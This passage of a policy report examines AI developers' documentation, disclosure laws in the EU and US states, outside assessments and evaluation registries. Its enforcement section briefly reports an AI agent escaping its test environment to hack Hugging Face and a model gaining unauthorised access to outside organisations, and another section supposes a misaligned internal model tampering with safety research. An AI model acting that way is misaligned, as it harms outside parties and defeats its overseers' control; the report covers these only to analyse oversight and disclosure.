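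Google now publishes much more documentation for its flagship models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gave more information than its earlier cards, and the company issued a separate safety report alongside it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, eighteen months earlier, had six or eight pages, depending on the count. Public criticism could explain the growth, but so could new laws, or models dangerous enough to need more tests.

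### Why a developer's safety staff leave details out

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spoke unusually frankly about these choices in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's criticisms of the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. For example, Google reported how persuasive the model was compared with others but not in absolute terms, and it relied on a cybersecurity test without publishing the scores.

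Shah's main answer to critics was that the report records Google's formal judgement that the model is safe to release, and that Google doesn't intend it to let outsiders check that judgement. Shah also said the team left out the cybersecurity scores because the test was still changing. Publishing details would have meant explaining in the next report why the old results were no longer comparable. Shah thought details belonged in research papers, which take longer because a test can be good enough to guide a decision well before it is ready to publish.

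Wiblin pointed out how convenient it is for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to describe. Shah replied that a bare score wouldn't help much anyway, since few readers know what 10 out of 12 on a hacking test means. Shah would rather have outside auditors look at the test questions and how Google graded the answers.

Wiblin and Shah disagreed more deeply about what documentation is for. Wiblin argued that people can predict how a company will behave with dangerous models only from how it behaves now, so a detailed report can earn trust. Shah divides requests from the safety community into those that make AI safer and those that ask a company to "pay costs to signal allegiance", and refuses the second kind. In this view, trying to look careful takes time away from being careful and tempts companies to boast of hours worked instead of results.

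Shah accepts that developers should publish a report but not that they owe readers enough detail to check it. This may help explain why publishing a card has become a norm while the contents of cards vary so much. Shah also had some evidence that extra detail goes unused. When policy specialists said they valued details about Google's tests, Shah asked whether they had read the paper explaining them, and usually they hadn't heard of it. But people who follow a release closely want the details the week of the release, and the paper may come months later.

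Readers also need to know who the auditors are for an audit to reassure them. Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named the outside testers of Gemini 3, who could at least have confirmed the basic facts.

The interview is good evidence of how one senior employee thinks, but Shah was defending an employer in public. Shah also had no part in the persuasion tests and could only guess why the team that ran them chose its graph.

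### An outside assessment with most of the evidence removed

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of the kind Shah prefers, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

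Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described what it removed as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

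This falls short of full disclosure. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether it chose the right one. But the arrangement partly solves a problem in the theory of unraveling, which is that readers often can't tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. Here they know that more evidence existed, that it mattered and that somebody outside the company had seen it. A registry could record the same three facts without publishing secrets.

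Outside reviewers with access can also correct what a company has published about itself. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

### Going first

OpenAI made two disclosures in November 2026 that other developers had avoided. The first was a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Technology companies, investigators and charities use such classifiers to find previously unidentified images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias et al., 2026) reports that other developers of these systems publish no model cards. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, co-wrote the paper.

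As that proposal asked, OpenAI's card breaks results down by age, race and sex. The classifier correctly flagged about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that companies stay silent because they fear criticism or even liability, and that none wanted to be first. OpenAI's figures show why, because the company is now publicly associated with a damaging number and its competitors are not.

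Rodriguez and colleagues tried to reduce that disadvantage. They praised OpenAI for revealing the gap but insisted that it investigate the causes and show improvement. They also told readers to expect similar gaps in classifiers without cards, which is close to what unraveling requires of readers. If customers follow this advice, staying silent will no longer be safer for developers, but it's too early to know whether any other developer will respond.

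The second disclosure got a response within two weeks. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure of how well the company's models predict text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on:

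log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki wanted developers to compare models on this measure and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared standards was more urgent.

Outsiders could use the figures immediately. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used the results for 13 models to estimate the rate of progress. It estimated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

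OpenAI also got public credit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing information even though doing so had real downsides for it, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's reaction: "More than Anthropic did!"

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as "responding in kind" but argued that the measure has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, so a developer could stay under a limit and still make its models more capable.

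Anthropic's response is the clearest case here of one developer disclosing something because another did. It fits the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each company does best by matching the other. A month earlier, Anthropic had removed evidence from METR's assessment on the grounds that the evidence could help competitors. The redacted evidence may not have included this curve, but a rival's disclosure seems to have made some openness about research progress more acceptable.

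However, two companies are too few to establish a norm, and both were already calling for limits on the pace of AI development, which gave them a reason to cooperate that most developers lack. The two sets of figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI tested its models on private text from its own codebase, which other companies can't use. A registry of perplexity scores would need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

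### What the people who fill in the forms say

Engineers write most documentation, and their decisions never reach the news. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and asked them to answer questions from the datasheet template. The practitioners' existing documentation was mostly ad hoc. They struggled to judge what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know, and they didn't connect the template's questions with the harms that datasheets are meant to prevent.

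These reasons differ from the ones companies give in public. A limitations section can stay empty because the person writing it can't picture the reader, even if nobody is hiding anything. The practitioners wanted forms that adapted to their project, fitted into the tools they already used and were filled in automatically where possible. A registry can offer the last two, but it can't adapt its fields to every project without losing the comparability that makes it useful. Automation also has a risk, as the automatically generated emissions sections on Hugging Face showed.

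Prompts may help developers write better documentation. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found a wide gap between public model cards and the original proposal for them. They then built a tool that prompts data scientists to complete a card, especially its ethics sections, while they develop a model. A laboratory study suggested that the tool would improve documentation quality. The participants did not have to consider legal review or competitors, so the study can't show whether a company would publish what they wrote.

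*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of how people use them. The obstacles it identifies include too little time and reward for the work, poor communication between teams, and forms that don't fit how people work. Staff who notice an ethical problem may also lack the power to act on it. Most of these problems are internal to a company, so outside pressure would help only if managers responded by giving staff more time or authority.

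Interviews like these are more useful for learning why developers omit information than for measuring how often they do. Fourteen people at one company can't represent the industry, and someone who left out a result for fear of a lawsuit may not admit it to a researcher. Heger's and Bhat's studies also predate the very long system cards of 2026, which cover risks that the original templates didn't include.

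### What readers say they need

If writers can't picture their readers, it would help if readers were more specific. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, published draft disclosure recommendations in 2026 and asked for comments. The recommendations are meant to help companies decide what to say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both have ties to the organisation, explain the approach using the accounting concept of materiality. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers.

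By this test, a fact can be essential in one document and useless in another. Benchmark scores may matter to a customer choosing a model but are unlikely to mean much to an investor, who would want to know where the company's main risks are, how its strategy compares with its competitors' and who on the board is responsible. Companies often describe their programmes and practices instead, which Allison-Hope and Wallace consider less likely to be material.

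Materiality could also settle part of the argument between Shah and the critics. Shah doubts that anyone would act differently after reading more about Google's tests, and the critics could answer by naming a decision that depends on the missing detail. For instance, a government deciding whether to restrict a model would need to know how close the model came to a danger level, not only that it stayed below it. But companies usually decide for themselves what is material, and a developer that would rather not publish a result can persuade itself that nobody needs it.

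## What changed when disclosure became law

Until 2025, a developer that skipped a model card or a safety framework risked bad publicity and little else. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since made parts of this documentation compulsory. Their laws mostly turned existing company practices into legal duties, and so far the public can read only a little more than before. Regulators have gained more, because they can now demand documents that companies never published.

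### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet these duties, and companies that don't sign it must comply in some other way.

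The American laws are narrower. SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois apply to frontier developers, while a second California law, AB 2013, covers training data. Much of the table below is based on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The thresholds refer to the number of computing operations used to train a model.

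| Law | Who is covered | What they disclose | Who sees it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Models of at least 10²³ operations | Technical documentation; training-data summary | Regulators and business users see the documentation, the public sees the summary | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | At least 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | Risk assessments; serious incidents | AI Office | Same |
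| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model; incidents; risks from internal use | The public sees the first two, a state office the others | January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Most generative AI systems offered in the state | High-level summary of training data | The public | January 2026 |
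| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Safety framework, including any use of outside evaluators; incidents; risks from internal use | The public sees the framework, the state the others | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety framework; incidents; compulsory outside evaluation | The public sees the framework, the state the incidents | Enacted 2026 |

The Code of Practice includes a model documentation form with fixed fields for a model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use. Companies that sign the Code fill in the form but don't have to publish it. The AI Office can ask for it, and companies that build on the model can get the parts they need. Like a registry, the form has common fields, but it doesn't create a public list.

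Providers publish the training-data summary on their own websites. They use a template from the European Commission to list, among other things, the web domains that supplied the most content. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

The penalties differ widely. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, according to Shen, Liu and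 colleagues (2026) in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*.

It isn't always clear which models the American laws cover. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Many developers no longer publish how much computing power they use, so the true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has to disclose anything.

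### One duty, from company policy to statute

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The history of the safety framework supports this conclusion.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, leading developers promised to publish similar documents. In 2025, Anthropic proposed to legislators that only the largest developers be required to publish how they handle severe risks. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to review it every year. Developers can put their transparency reports in system cards, so companies that already published thorough cards could keep their format. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed in 2026.

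A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law as well as a promise, and it must publish a justification for any material change to the framework. But the company still writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal duties by revising it, and general explanations can leave room for unannounced changes.

Legislators tended to drop duties that companies had not already accepted. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on companies that supply computing power. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed that requirement from the final text. New York's legislators removed a similar one from the RAISE Act. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside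 evaluators.

But not everything in these laws was common practice. Illinois kept a requirement for outside evaluation. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. AB 2013 and the EU both now require, in some form, the detailed descriptions of training data that developers had long avoided giving. CSIS's conclusion therefore fits safety frameworks well, audits and incident reports less well, and training data hardly at all.

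Developers and legislators also influenced each other. CSIS describes companies, academics and campaigners who worked on several of these documents at once, so some developers may have published frameworks early because they expected a law. If so, the voluntary practice that legislators copied was partly a response to expected legislation.

### Training data and the three disclosure fallacies

AB 2013 is a useful contrast because it required disclosures that companies did not want to make. Shen and colleagues follow the bill from its introduction in January 2024. Supporters argued that people cannot choose sensibly between AI products without knowing what data went into them. Opponents objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that the bill's terms were vague. Legislators then reduced "a description" of each dataset to "a high-level summary", allowed developers to give the number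 of data points as a range, and limited the bill to generative AI.

Shen and colleagues identify three mistaken assumptions behind laws like this one, which they call fallacies.

They call the first a specification gap, where the information a law requires can't achieve the law's purpose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to say whether its datasets include any copyrighted material, and the answer is almost certainly yes for every large model. She would need a way to submit the book and get a yes or no, which no current law provides. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether the data represent the whole population would need a large random sample of the data, not just a description of the sources.

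The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues draw on food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI documentation. In 1994, US regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two responsible agencies later stopped checking labels this way. AI disclosures are even harder to verify because a model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it. AB 2013 also names no enforcement agency. A private party can sue only if the missing disclosure caused it to lose money, and that is much harder to prove than harm from the use of the data.

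Even an accurate disclosure can have little effect. If every good model was trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, food companies began to list it more often, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little.

Companies' disclosures under AB 2013 look rather similar. OpenAI briefly described broad categories, such as public data and data from partners and users. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, acknowledging that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. This wording protects Google from an accusation of concealment but does not help an author. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. xAI sued to block the law,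 arguing that it would destroy trade secrets and compel speech. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the published statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

This is good evidence that a legal duty can produce a document that contains little information. The duty may still have been useful, because Google's statement and Anthropic's longer one might not exist without it. We also can't tell from this what a better-drafted law would achieve.

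Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website, in effect a shared registry, where every covered company would submit its disclosures. They also think journalists, academics and nonprofits are more likely than ordinary customers to read them. The EU has a common format, but its summaries are still spread across company websites. A registry would make summaries easier for those readers to find and make missing ones obvious. It would not narrow the specification gap, because collecting vague summaries in one place does not make them more specific.

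### Models used inside the company

Developers publish system cards when they release models, but they may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Such a model could be writing code, generating training data for its successors or running experiments. If it were misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend), it could tamper with safety research or with later models while the public had no document about it.

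SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send California regular summaries of their assessments. The RAISE Act requires confidential quarterly summaries, and the EU's Code asks companies to describe how they use a model in their own development work. None specifies in much detail what companies should report.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill this in. They propose questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and would start with four:

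- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most promising for a registry because the answer includes a number. If a company's figure fell from 90% to 40% over a year, regulators would know that it was relying more on AI to build AI, even if every other answer stayed the same.

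Their definition covers any model a company uses for sensitive internal work, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting on a model's research work by offering the same model to the public.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card. It would come out every 90 days, or sooner if something important changed, because a report tied to releases would miss the internal research done between them. The public would get a summary, while regulators and auditors would see sensitive details such as how safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues would also keep some computing figures private, because a company that learned its rival was putting far more computing power into automated research might speed up too.

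Developers already publish some of this information. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic disclosed a 24-hour period of safety testing before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview widely, and that OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The proposal would therefore extend existing practice, though companies now choose which of these facts to reveal.

The claim that developers have little incentive to mislead is harder to accept. Charnock and colleagues argue that SB 53 creates a written record that regulators could use if a company's statements turned out to be false. But someone has to discover that they are false, and the quarterly summaries are confidential. Charnock and colleagues recognise that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, and point to a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their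 most capable internal models. Such access seems much more valuable than a written record that outsiders cannot test.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce the EU's duties until a year after they began. Its powers started on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and it asks extra questions of those whose models pose systemic risk.

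*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The second group was aimed especially at companies that had neither joined voluntary talks with the office nor published a training-data summary. If this account is right, the missing summaries attracted attention only once the office could punish companies for them.

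Two incidents that summer tested the rules further. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

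A Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. These accounts describe questions and warnings but no fines. A company can ignore a journalist's question, as xAI did over Grok 4, but a misleading answer to a formal request from the AI Office can itself lead to a fine.

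In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. In 2025, critics of Google and xAI could accuse them only of breaking promises or falling behind their peers. The Midas Project could cite a statute, although its argument still depended on wording that OpenAI had written.

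US federal law does not yet require any of this. A June 2026 executive order lets companies volunteer to give the government access to models before release. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years.

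In August the bill was still waiting for committee consideration, and one representative wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Have developers disclosed more?

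Some documents appeared so close to legal deadlines that the law may have prompted them. xAI's late card for Grok 4 was one, though criticism from rivals may also have prompted it. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The law almost certainly prompted this framework, since its stated purpose is compliance. Anthropic kept its voluntary policy as a separate document, which lets it promise more in that policy than it is legally bound to do under the framework.

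Another way to look for an effect is to compare companies that signed the EU's Code with companies that didn't. Seven of the 13 developers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index had signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. They averaged 49 points out of 100. The other six, including xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety, averaged 31.

This gap of about 19 points shouldn't be credited to the Code, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that cooperate with regulators may also cooperate with researchers. Five of the seven signatories wrote their own reports for the index, compared with two of the other six companies, and writing a report tends to raise a company's score. The gap is only 8 points among companies that wrote reports and about 10 among those that didn't. Two signatories, IBM and Writer, also sell mainly to businesses,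 which expect more documentation. The other five signatories average 36.

The earlier scores also give little reason to think the Code made its signatories more open. In 2024, before the Code existed, the same seven companies averaged 52, so their average fell slightly after they signed. Scores for AI21 Labs and Meta, the only two non-signatories scored in both years, fell by an average of 19 points. Two companies are far too few to establish that the Code protected its signatories from a similar fall, and most of the index's questions had also changed.

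There is also little reason to expect the Code to raise public scores quickly. Its documentation form goes to the AI Office and business customers, while index scores are based mostly on public information, so a company could complete the whole form without raising its score.

### Does a law strengthen the norm or replace it?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. There are three main reasons to think compulsory transparency would also strengthen the norm of publishing.

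The first change is greater certainty about which releases need a transparency report and when it is due. In 2025 Google could justify releasing a model without a report by calling the release experimental, and OpenAI could do the same by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model. It also defines "frontier model", so developers can no longer use their own definition, though outsiders often can't check whether a model meets the law's threshold.

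A law also spreads the burden, and in the threshold model, compelling the most reluctant developers can bring in the rest. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. That fits a company willing to be audited if its rivals must be too, but OpenAI may also want one federal law to replace several state laws. Its support for the bill is weak evidence of either motive.

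Penalties are the most obvious reason a law would change what companies disclose, but their effect depends on their size and on who can see a breach. The AI Office's requests suggest that the threat of large fines can get a regulator information that companies left out of their voluntary documents. Most of that information stays with the regulator, though, where other developers can't see it. A duty to file confidentially may therefore change what companies do without leading them to expect disclosure from each other.

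The main worry about disclosure laws is that companies will disclose only the legal minimum. The best evidence is the short statements OpenAI and Google published under AB 2013. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed list could become a ceiling on what developers disclose. But safety documents have mostly exceeded the minimum. Google's long report on Gemini 4 went well beyond what SB 53 requires, so the law at least didn't stop the company's safety reporting from growing.

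Liability can also make a company's lawyers cautious. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest account of training data gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. If a full disclosure added a 1% chance of losing a $10 million case, its expected cost would be $100,000, forty times the maximum penalty for one violation of AB 2013. Unless a court counted many violations, the company would do better to stay vague and risk the fine.

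The same caution may affect safety frameworks now that developers have to follow them. The accusation against OpenAI depended on a specific commitment, and a vaguer one would have been safer for the company. Zhu found many weakened commitments, but several of the revisions predate SB 53, so the law can't have been the only cause.

Liability could explain why the results differ so much between subjects. A thorough report on safety tests can reassure customers and regulators, and it rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Listing data sources wins few customers and can lead to a lawsuit. A legal duty to disclose is therefore most likely to support a norm where candour carries little legal risk. Where the risk is high, the law also needs large penalties, checks on accuracy or some protection for companies that tell the truth.

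## Registries run by researchers, industry and international bodies

Shen and colleagues wanted developers to file their training-data disclosures in one public place. Similar registries already exist for test results and safety practices, although no law created them. They differ most in who writes the entries. In some registries, developers write entries about themselves, while outsiders compile others from what developers and independent testers have published.

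This difference affects what a blank field means. If the developer filled in the form, it saw the question and left it unanswered. If an outsider filled it in, the developer may have published the answer somewhere the outsider didn't look. Critics have to rule that out before they blame a developer for a blank.

### Reports that companies file about themselves

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, collects reports on how organisations manage AI risks. The G7 group of large economies asked it to do this after launching a voluntary code of conduct in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invites any organisation that develops, provides or deploys advanced AI to submit a report at any time. The OECD publishes the reports online.

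The form opened in February 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and by the end of the year there were 25. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version of the form, which brought in 31 reports between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

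The OECD had also invited a wider range of organisations, which may explain some of the apparent revival. At the launch, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 that had pledged to report. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic. It also included a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. At least 20 of the listed organisations had not reported by September, and the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next review from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Whether a norm forms among frontier developers depends much more on which companies report than on how many do.

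The form covers seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and how to label AI-generated content. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), reviewers found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare. The new form combines some written answers with tick-boxes, so readers can count responses. For example, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Twenty of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight assess both the model and the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

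A tick shows only that a company says it does something. *Unmitigated?* also points out that a company can complete the new form without naming any risk it faces or saying which safeguard addresses which risk. It recommends asking about a fixed list of safeguards and the risk each one addresses.

The OECD saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" in the first round, but its analysis covered only 20 organisations that had chosen to report, so it is weak evidence about companies that had not. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participants found the process useful for coordinating and building expertise within their organisations. This benefit is more modest, but it could matter even if few outsiders read the reports, because poor communication between teams is one reason documentation fails.

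The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar collection. Stanford CRFM (2025) puts all 13 reports from the latest edition on one page, including the six that the researchers wrote themselves. The index may include a report on a company that declined to write one, whereas a company that ignores the OECD doesn't appear in the OECD's collection.

The index covers only one model per company in each edition, so its entries become outdated quickly. The reports on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and all three companies have since released newer flagship models. Readers therefore can't use the index to check whether a company published a system card with its latest release.

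### Hugging Face as a host

Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, so the fields it chooses for model pages affect what they write. Examples include the automatically generated emissions sections on old model cards and Community Evals, its newer system for test scores.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a shared system for reporting benchmark scores. A benchmark's owner registers it and specifies how to run the test. Developers store their scores in a structured file beside the model, and Hugging Face displays each score on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* notes that scores on model cards had often come from the model's author. Now any user can propose a score. A label shows where each score came from, and the site records who changed what and when.

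An entry requires only the benchmark, the task and the score, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The source and any notes on how the tester ran the model are optional. A developer can therefore complete an entry without giving readers enough information to repeat the test. Developers could come to treat this low minimum as the most they need to disclose.

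Developers can also reject or hide scores that other people submit for their models. Some control is reasonable, since anyone can submit a wrong number, but it lets a developer keep an accurate but unflattering result off its model's page. The system can't show scores for models without a Hugging Face page, which excludes many closed models, including some of the most capable.

### Every Eval Ever

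In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, launched Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of test results. It covers both closed and open models. Anyone can contribute, and the results come from leaderboards, papers and the logs of testing software.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses an early Meta model, LLaMA 65B, to show why a registry of test results needs to record how each test was run. Different sources gave the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because the testers had used different software, which a leaderboard that lists only scores doesn't show.

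Each record in the repository therefore covers:

- who ran the test, and whether they were the model's developer or independent of it
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
- what settings they used
- what the score means, including whether higher is better
- optionally, the model's answer to each question

Software converts results from three common testing programs into this format and checks each record before it enters the repository. Nobody can quietly overwrite a record, and if two results conflict, both stay. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

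Details of how a score was calculated can change how a reader interprets it. OpenAI proposed comparing companies by perplexity, which depends on a model's average prediction error. Some testers calculate that average per token and others per word. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error gives the model Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. A registry that listed perplexity without the unit would make one model look like two models of quite different quality.

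A model's answers to individual questions can reveal testing errors that its average score does not. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared the results with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia did give answers, though few were right. A technical fault probably caused the empty answers, but anyone who had seen only the official score would have blamed the model.

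Most records lack much of this detail because the repository accepts partial records. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, 100% of records included the model's name, but only 27% included the platform that ran the model, 23% the temperature setting, and 3% the model's size. Without this weighting, only about 2% of all results included the platform, so the formats that supply the most results tend to omit it.

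Accepting partial records makes sense for a new repository, since strict requirements would have kept most existing results out. Batzner and colleagues also limited the fields mainly to information that at least one existing tool or publication already reported. The format therefore mostly standardizes existing good practice, as the state laws on safety frameworks do.

### Tracing a score through five levels

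*Evaluation Cards* is a website built on this repository. It combines the results with benchmark descriptions and basic facts about the models, and shows what is missing. Its designers reviewed 52 papers on good testing practice to decide what a complete report should contain.

One of its main functions is to trace a score back to a specific test. Someone might read that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. *Evaluation Cards* breaks that claim into five levels:

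| Level | What it identifies | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The rule for calculating the score | Accuracy |

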